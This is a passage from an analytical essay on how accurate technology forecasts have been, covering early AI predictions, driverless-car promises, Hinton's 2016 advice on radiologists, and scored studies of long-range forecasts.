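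It would have been hard to know in 1965 how seriously to take Dreyfus. He had no background in computing and compared those who did to alchemists, and they mostly ignored him. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with the sceptics after 40 hours of study at the time, but admits that he reads the report knowing what happened next.

Criticism by James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge, had more immediate consequences. As McCarthy explains in his review, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), the head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main source of money for university research, asked Lighthill to survey the field. The council published the survey as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), with comments from four other scientists, including Michie.

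Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to link the other two. He thought the first two were worthwhile but the third had failed, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy objected that this division left out the main scientific aim, to study intelligence itself, apart from any application and from how brains work.

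The two sides disagreed less about the technical problem than the dispute suggests. Michie, who defended the field, also called the combinatorial explosion its "natural enemy". Lighthill's judgement held up well for the next ten or fifteen years, when programs with detailed knowledge of one subject did useful work and general problem solvers did not. It looks worse over fifty years, because general methods succeeded once computers could learn from very large amounts of data. The British government used his report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

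### After 1973: fewer dates and narrower aims

Older researchers realised during the 1970s that their timetables had been far too short, and most stopped giving dates. Muehlhauser notes that a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. According to Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would take "five to 500 years" and that the field first needed conceptual breakthroughs.

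In June 1972, ten men from AI research and related industries met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and that the men said it partly because their funding was under threat.

Work continued, mostly on smaller problems. Newell, however, spent the rest of his career trying to overcome the inflexibility of his early programs and build a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). Many others turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, selected the parts for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company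 an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before many of its investors lost money.

Accounts differ on how bad the 1970s were for AI research. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from about 1973, when the American defence research agency cut its support and Lighthill's report came out. But in his history of the field, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

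Armstrong and colleagues found that over a third of 95 dated predictions made between 1950 and 2012 put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. This gives some support to the common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in about twenty years ever since the 1950s, but the predictions do not come from a consistent sample of researchers across those decades. Muehlhauser sorted an overlapping set of 65 predictions and found that 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

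Muehlhauser concludes that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that excitement in the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems. He calls the evidence mixed, and there were exceptions. Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build "intelligent computers", and a 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, though most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser is probably right, so the disappointments of the 1960s and the 1980s should not count as two failures of the same forecast.

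Researchers in the 1980s also remembered the earlier failure. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a panel they held in 1984, near the height of the boom. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, and urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public before expectations got too high.

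## Driverless cars and automated radiology: forecasts of the 2010s

Expectations of AI rose again in the 2010s, when neural networks became much better at recognising what is in a picture. Driving a car and reading a medical scan both seemed to depend heavily on that skill. Company executives began predicting dates for the arrival of driverless cars, and a leading AI scientist advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Both forecasts are recent enough that the delays can be traced almost month by month.

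### The promises about driverless cars

The table lists seven well-known promises, with the errors on unmet ones counted to 2026.

| Company | Made | Promise | Due | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Its successor Waymo opened a driverless taxi service near Phoenix in 2020 | +3 years |
| Nissan | 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Its cars still need a driver | At least +6 years |
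| Ford | 2016 | Large numbers of taxis with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford gave up the project in 2022 | At least +5 years |
| Lyft | 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drive most of them | At least +5 years |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise sold rides in San Francisco from 2022 and closed in 2024 | +3 years for a small service, at least +7 at scale |
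| Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | A fleet of a few thousand | At least +4 years |
| Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Nowhere near a million | At least +6 years |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has checked forecasts of this kind every January since he published his own in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. The deadlines for 18 have passed, and he scores none of those as met.

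His test is strict. He doesn't count Waymo's cars as driverless because they can get advice from a remote worker when they are stuck. He is right that people in 2017 expected a car that needed no help and that a family could own. But 2020 is a reasonable answer for someone who only wanted to know when taxis would start running without a driver.

On that looser reading, one of Brooks's own forecasts was too cautious. He did not expect a driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within a limited area, before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, a signed error of about −8 years. He was more accurate about how fast the taxis would spread, writing in 2018 that they would not be in ten major American cities before 2025. They reached ten in 2026.

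Tesla has scaled back or missed its more recent targets within months. In October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year. By November he was promising to double the fleet, which would take it from the original 30 cars to about 60. He had also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of 2025, but according to Brooks it reached none of them.

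### Why the demonstrations misled people

Driverless cars had been demonstrated decades earlier. In 1987 a team led by Ernst Dickmanns in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway, at 90 kilometres an hour, while the people aboard kept their hands off the controls. Brooks thinks researchers then spent thirty years on the driving and very little time on the other things a taxi has to do, such as picking people up and coping with passengers.

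Ordinary driving also turned out to be easier than handling strange situations, which a large fleet meets every day and which may each be new to the software. In November 2025 Brooks was taking a delivery on his steep street when an empty Waymo came down the hill towards the delivery truck. A nine-foot load was sticking out of the back of the truck, and he thought the car had not detected the man unloading it. Brooks had to walk at the car three times to make it back away. He thinks a human driver would have understood the scene at once and turned round.

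A single unusual event can also affect hundreds of cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that this is safe. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. Waymo said it had added the confirmation step when its fleet was smaller.

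How often the cars need help is disputed. California's figures suggest that they need it much less often than every few miles, which Brooks reports is a common belief. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The count is of stops, so it may leave out advice given to moving cars.

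Proving that driverless cars are safe takes a very large number of miles. American roads have a death rate, r, of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of their covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). For that chance to fall below 5%, n must be at least 3 ÷ r, so an operator would need to cover 250 million miles without a death. When General Motors made its promise in late 2017, Waymo's test cars had driven about 4 million miles on public roads in eight years. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone, a pace at which 250 million would take less than two years. Minor crashes are far more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner. But regulators are reluctant to allow a large fleet without evidence of safety, and most of that evidence comes from running one.

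Regulators can withdraw permission for driverless cars after one bad accident. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not open about what had happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) reports that officials were already worried about traffic jams and blocked emergency vehicles. California ordered Cruise's cars off the road, and General Motors disbanded Cruise a year later.

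Each new city also needs its own preparation. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, and it pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. It also admits customers gradually, and in September 2026 it began letting in people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later anyone in San Diego or Tampa could use the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Denver will be a harder test because it is the first of Waymo's cities to get heavy snow every winter.

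### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo now serves 14 American cities, up from five at the start of the year. In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The company doesn't publish fleet sizes for each city, so the figures below are outside estimates. The 2025 figures come from Brooks, and the 2026 figures are Bloomberg's, as reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026).

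| City | Waymo cars, August 2025 | Waymo cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco area | 800 | Over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | Over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | Over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | Over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | Over 200 |
| Nine newer cities | None in service | Over 500 |

California's regulator publishes the best figures on trips. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But it gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, and it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July. Nationally, even the 4 million trips a month in Herger's headline, which is phrased as a question, would be about 130,000 a day, compared with the million a day in Waymo's 2018 plan.

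Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which figures exist. The regulator counts even slight contact, so this rate isn't comparable with ordinary accident statistics. In Waymo's own comparison, which covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but the difference is large.

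The driverless taxi came about three years late in one suburb and several years later in most big cities. It now has many customers, and the unmet promises are mostly about scale and price. Driverless taxis were supposed to be so cheap that people would stop owning cars, and Lyft's president expected private ownership to have all but ended in major American cities by 2025. Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in California, and Brooks thinks profits will depend on how often people have to step in.

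### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

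The ten years ended in 2026. American hospitals have kept training more radiologists. This table shows the number of first-year and second-year entry places in diagnostic radiology, added up from figures in AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

| Year | Places offered | Places filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 |
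| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 |

The number of working radiologists in the United States grew about 10% over ten years, and demand grew faster. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure, $520,000, and a 48% rise since 2015. Consumer prices rose about 36% over the same decade, so most of that increase was inflation.

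Hospitals also bought many AI tools. By the end of March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical devices that use AI, 1,164 of them for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. The total had passed 1,600 by September, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Radiologists mostly use these tools to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and summarise reports, three of them told CNN for *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

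In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis. That makes his forecast easier to defend, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, since they are trained for the whole job. Even the narrower forecast is hard to score. A model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays in 2017, a year after he spoke, but there is little evidence on whether AI reads the full range of everyday scans better than radiologists do. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, MIT researchers found registered prospective trials for just 0.3% of the radiology tools that the FDA had cleared by December 2025.

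### Why good test results did not remove the job

Most of the tools on sale in 2025 performed one task on one type of image, such as checking a chest scan for a broken rib. A radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the tools dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of scans.

Automated radiology tools did worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points, because other hospitals use different equipment and keep records differently. Test sets tend to leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, so they contain too many easy cases. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

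Doctors behave differently when a machine is helping them. In 1998 the FDA approved early software for reading mammograms after it improved accuracy in trials, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies than clinics without it but did not find more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films unaided caught 68%. Some of the first group seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, worries that trainees will be especially prone to this, since they can't recognise a machine's mistake until they understand the task themselves.

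The law and insurance also keep a doctor in the process. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. These rules could change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, and in November it gave priority status to software that drafts whole radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

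Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the other 64% included meals, teaching, and procedures that many radiologists never perform, so a typical radiologist probably spends a good deal more than 36% of their time reading scans.

Whether reading scans takes up a third or most of a radiologist's time, growing demand could absorb the gain from AI within a decade. Suppose reading takes 36% of the time and AI halves it. The same work then takes 18% less time, so each radiologist can handle about 22% more. Demand for complex scans in Britain has been growing by 5.9% a year, which would use up that gain in about three and a half years. If reading takes 70% of the time, the gain is 54% and lasts seven and a half years. Faster reading may itself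 increase demand. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans much faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that 75% of radiology departments in Britain used AI, but only one in five said it had reduced their workload.

### What people did because they expected early arrival

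Some medical students did avoid radiology. Of 101 students surveyed in São Paulo, 26 had considered the specialty, and 11 of those had dropped the idea because of AI, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*. Those 26 students are a very small group, and their reasons were self-reported.

In the United States the forecast had little visible effect on the supply of radiologists. The number of applicants fell 15.5% from 2023 to 2026, according to APDR, the programme directors' association, but applicants still far outnumbered places, so the places were filled. The shortage owes more to stagnant funding for training, early retirements and the growing number of scans than to the forecast, as RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* explains.

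Many Tesla customers paid thousands of dollars extra for self-driving software, partly because the company had told them their cars could soon earn money as taxis. In 2024 Musk said the taxi service would use a specially built vehicle instead.

In May 2018 voters in Nashville, Tennessee, rejected a $5.4 billion public transport plan centred on light rail, by 64% to 36%. Opponents had argued that driverless cars would soon make trains obsolete, but the plan would also have raised taxes, so it's hard to know how many votes that argument changed. In 2024 the city approved a $3.1 billion plan for buses, pavements and traffic signals, with no light rail. By September 2026 Waymo had a little over 100 cars in Nashville. If each makes about 24 trips a day, as Waymo's cars in California do, together they make perhaps 2,400.

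Other well-known reactions to these forecasts never became decisions. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that around 2018 many people feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. There seems to be no good record of haulage firms recruiting fewer drivers because of this fear. In 2026 some American hospital chiefs talked about letting AI read scans alone. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, one of them, David Lubarsky, later said that people had misrepresented him and that he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially normal scans. American training programmes did the opposite of what Hinton advised.

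### What acting on the radiology forecast would have cost

If American programmes had followed Hinton's advice and admitted nobody for five years from 2017, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists, since programmes were offering roughly 1,100 places a year. That shortfall would be in addition to the 7,469 posts that employers were already trying to fill. Training takes five years after medical school, so a programme that reopened in 2022 would produce its first new radiologist in 2027.

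Ignoring Hinton's advice was also risky. If he had been right, several thousand doctors would have spent five years learning a skill that had lost much of its value. But they would still have been doctors, and most could have retrained. Hospitals could not recover as easily from five years without new trainees.

British figures give a rough idea of what such a shortage costs, although Britain's has other causes. The Royal College of Radiologists, which campaigns for more posts, estimates that the country has 2,313 fewer consultants than it needs, a shortfall of 32%. In 2025 the health service spent £362 million on outside firms, overtime and temporary staff to cover the work. That is about £157,000 for each missing consultant, compared with about £120,000 to employ one, based on the College's figures. Even so, four in five heads of department knew of patients whose condition had worsened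 because of delays. The College estimates from an economic model that 10% more training places would save £100 million after ten years and close half of the gap.

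## Large collections of old forecasts, scored for accuracy

To measure how often forecasts go wrong, researchers have taken documents containing many forecasts and checked as many as they could, rather than only famous failures. In several such studies since about 2000, the share of forecasts that researchers judged right ranged from 14% to about 80%. Much of the difference comes from how they defined "right".

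### One hundred innovations expected by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) revisited the list after the century ended. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45% did, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

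About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with about 50% at most in any other field. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap long-distance communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its equipment was already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to expect that trend to continue.

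The panel counted an innovation if it arrived at any point in the 33 years to 2000, so the scores don't measure whether Kahn and Wiener knew when to expect each one.

Kahn and Wiener also came closer than most forecasters to saying how confident they were. After the main list they gave 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of 5 to 1 in favour, or a probability of about 83%. Everything on the main list should have been likelier than that, so at least 83 of its 100 innovations should have arrived. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he finds it hard to imagine that they really expected nearly all of such a radical list to happen. Kahn and Wiener had also written that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

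### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest overall score. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology, nearly all for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army planning project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and at least four of them scored each forecast.

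The average mark was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better. Those about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

These marks are high partly because the test was easy. A technology counted as available if any country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental version in use, even if nobody had bought it in quantity. The list also included nearly opposite forecasts. One was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, so one of the two was almost bound to score well.

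Kott and Perconti did not look for important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention, a more serious gap that they acknowledge. An army can suffer as much from a weapon nobody predicted as from one that was predicted but never arrived. They also cite a small study of mental health care, in which 13 of 18 forecasts made in 1981 were right thirty years later. Half of the 18 were forecasts that something would not happen.

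### The 30% rule

Forecasts are less accurate when they are judged on timing as well as on whether the event happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) used about 300 forecasts that a consulting firm had checked for the Pentagon, and counted a forecast as right only if the event happened close to the stated year. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of those looking further ahead did. Methods that relied on expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave more accurate dates.

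The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy then paid the same firm to study longer-range forecasts on more subjects. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including UN population projections, two NASA studies and *The Year 2000*. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. The analysts extracted 769 forecasts, and 761 were clear enough to assess. They established what had happened for 435 and excluded 12 extreme cases from the statistical tests, leaving 423.

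A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it was made and the date it was for. Mullins counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the horizon, on either side of the forecast year:

|actual year − forecast year| ≤ 0.3 × horizon.

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003 for the forecast to count as correct. An arrival in either 1995 or 2005 counted as a failure. If a document gave a range of years, the event had to happen within that range.

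The 1976 fusion plan fails this test. Its reference date of 1998 was 22 years ahead, which allows an error of 6.6 years either way, for a window of roughly 1991 to 2004. Some people remember the plan as "fusion by 2000", which would make the horizon 24 years and the window roughly 1993 to 2007. No demonstration reactor appeared in either window. The test does not account for Congress never providing the money on which the date depended.

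The table gives Mullins's results by subject.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

These rows add up to 147 correct forecasts out of 435, though the study's other tables give 152. Either way, about a third were right. Technology forecasts were slightly more accurate than average, and not significantly less accurate than forecasts of population, which changes slowly.

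The documents that dealt mostly with technology varied widely in accuracy. In one NASA study, which extended measured trends in space technology, 19 of 28 forecasts were right. In another, in which NASA specialists judged trends less formally, 15 of 37 were right. In a 1964 RAND Corporation report based on expert opinion, 11 of 61 were right. These results fit the pattern Fye and colleagues found, but each method's score depends heavily on one or two documents, so the method may not explain the difference.

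It's hard to say whether 37% is good. Mullins compared the results with random guessing, which she estimated would be right 21% of the time. She assumed an event was equally likely in any of 59 years, then averaged the width of the allowed window over horizons from 1 to 36 years. But every forecast in the study was for at least ten years ahead, and longer horizons get wider windows. Averaging over horizons of 10 to 36 years instead gives 25%, which technology forecasters still beat, though not by much.

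The study also concludes that every forecasting method was better than guessing, but its test could show only that a method was worse. Expert opinion was right 17% of the time, below even the 21% estimate for guessing. The gap was too small to prove that expert opinion was worse than guessing, but that isn't evidence that it was better.

Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons. The share right was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The wider windows may also help explain this, since a ten-year forecast has a seven-year window and a thirty-year forecast has a 19-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that accuracy declined steeply at longer horizons.

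### Whether forecasters are usually too early

One of Mullins's main findings is that long-range forecasts are as likely to give too late a date as too early a one. Fye and colleagues found the same for technology alone. If these findings were complete, the famous late technologies would be matched by about as many that arrived earlier than forecast.

Mullins's averages for each method look balanced. Weighted by the number of events, they imply that events came about a year sooner than forecast on average (a mean signed error of about −1 year). The average miss in either direction was about six years.

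However, a forecast can have a date error only if the event has happened, and 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis had one. Most of the other 187 were for events that had not happened when the analysts checked. Some predicted that an existing condition would continue, and the analysts did not look for a later date for those. If early and late arrivals were about equally common among the 236, no more than about 118 events came early, which is fewer than the number that had not happened at all.

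The date of the study also limited how much lateness it could record. Many of the forecasts were for 2000, and the analysts finished in 2018, so they could record an event due in 2000 as at most 18 years late, but it could be 30 years early. An error of +30 years, like the one on Simon's chess forecast, could appear only if the forecast was for 1988 or earlier.

Some of the early arrivals are also doubtful. In 1964 RAND's experts expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The analysts matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and so recorded it as arriving 22 years before the forecast, though they suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. Of the 12 extreme cases that Mullins removed, nine were early, and five of those events had supposedly happened before the forecast was made.

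Dates that were too early and too late balance out only among forecasts that came true within the period of the study. If events that had not happened by the end of the study are counted as late, the predicted dates tend to be too early. The size of this tendency is unknown for technology forecasts because the report does not break down the date errors by subject.

### How far to trust the scores

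Open Philanthropy had paid for the Mullins study, and in a 2019 survey for the same organization, Muehlhauser warned against drawing major conclusions from the study. He had looked for long-range forecasting exercises that could show how accurate such forecasts tend to be, but found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem in scoring old forecasts. RAND's experts forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer might qualify, or a program that does well only on intelligence tests, or perhaps nothing that existed in 2000. Even among the forecasts that Mullins's team managed to check, 41% needed at least moderate interpretation.

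Another problem is that the team could not check 326 of the 761 forecasts, and nobody knows whether these did better or worse than the rest. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of them were wrong and 63% if all of them were right. The true figure is probably far from either extreme, but forecasts that are hard to check may well differ in accuracy from those about things that governments measure every year.

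Almost none of the documents gave probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she gave each event a 50% chance and badly if she gave each one 90%. Without probabilities, a success rate reflects how bold the forecasts were as much as how good they were, because anyone can score well with safe predictions, such as that the world's population will grow.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He asked Arb, a small research group, to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for having been right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction. Among predictions looking at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were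 right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Leech summed up the writers as not great but not terrible in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022).

Karnofsky argues that these were casual guesses by novelists, so people who weigh evidence and argue with their critics should be able to do better. He was answering the objection that nobody should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously because such forecasts have always been hopeless. He admits he has no benchmark for a good score and that others could read the same predictions differently.

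In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of the futurists had been too vague to score. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. An often-repeated claim puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%.

Part of the gap comes from how strictly the predictions were marked. Luu gave credit only for predictions that were true as written. Karnofsky relied on two earlier assessments of Kurzweil and counted predictions rated "weakly true" as correct, which Luu regards as rounding up. But strict marking can't account for everything. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. By 2016 he had pushed the date back 18 years, to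 2029.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much the scores depend on who assigns them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten predictions that both the model and Arb had picked out, they scored seven the same.

Karnofsky's evidence is good enough to reject the idea that long-range forecasts are worthless, but it doesn't provide a success rate to apply to a new forecast, which was Muehlhauser's concern. Luu's results also give reason to distrust the boldest forecasters, who tended to apply one big idea, such as ever faster exponential growth, to everything. He found better records among people with detailed knowledge of one industry. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, was right on about half of nine predictions he made in 2004. But Luu picked these people from memory because he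 already thought they had done well, so their records are a poor test of whether expertise helps.

### Technologies that came sooner than experts expected

Experts have also been far too pessimistic. In a 1908 speech to a French audience, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903, so the signed error is −48 years. Wright told the story against himself seven years after the remark, which he had made at a discouraging time and not as a considered forecast.

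Enrico Fermi is a weaker example. In 1939, according to his fellow physicist Leo Szilard, he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. His own team produced one in Chicago in December 1942. That doesn't show he was wrong, because he gave a probability, not a date, and events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The account also relies on Szilard's memory many years later.

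Business leaders have made similar mistakes. Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share. Luu points out that Ballmer's information was as good as that of the Microsoft executives who had foreseen the internet's importance a decade earlier.

These anecdotes were chosen because the experts were wrong. RAND's 1964 report is more useful because it was scored as a whole. It supplied nearly all of the 58 expert-opinion forecasts in Mullins's analysis. Only 19 of the 58 events had happened by 2018, but they came an average of six years earlier than the experts had expected. That average excludes the bazooka and the other extreme cases, though some of the remaining early dates may have similar problems. The experts seem to have overestimated how long the successful technologies would take, and to have been too hopeful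 about a larger number that did not work.

A scored date can mislead if it comes from a different technology than the one forecast. In 1975 NASA forecast that imaging radars on spacecraft would send 37 megabits a second in 1990 and 45 in 1995. Mullins's team found that the Landsat 4 satellite could already send 85 in 1982, which would put the forecast dates 8 and 13 years too late. But Landsat 4 carried optical scanners and no imaging radar, so its data rate doesn't show when imaging radars reached the forecast rates.

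Errors like Wright's are probably rarer in these collections than among predictions in general, because people who think a technology is fifty years away seldom write a report about it. None of the forecasts Mullins studied said that something would not happen before a certain date.

### How much the famous failures owe to selection

Many technologies in the scored collections arrived roughly when forecasters said they would, unlike those on the list of famous failures. If someone had studied only fusion and machine translation and therefore added thirty years to every forecast, they would have been badly wrong about most of the computing and communications technology in *The Year 2000*.

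Still, late technologies are common in these collections too. About 55 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were not judged to have arrived by 2000. In Mullins's analysis, 44% of forecasts across all subjects had not been recorded as coming true by 2018. Kott and Perconti used an easier test, and 15 of their 81 forecasts scored less than half marks. The share of forecasts that had not come true when checked ranges from about a fifth to a little over half, depending on the collection and the test.

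The famous cases are also more ambitious than most scored forecasts, which are about fairly modest things, such as a better sensor or a guided mortar round. A list full of modest forecasts will have a higher success rate than a list of inventions that would change how everyone lives. Luu's futurists mostly predicted sweeping changes, and the most accurate futurist he could score was right a tenth of the time. Computing has the best record of any field in Albright's study, and forecasters did well when they expected computers to become cheaper and more common. But they did badly when they expected computers to think, and two of the best-known failures, machine translation and human-level AI, are computing forecasts.

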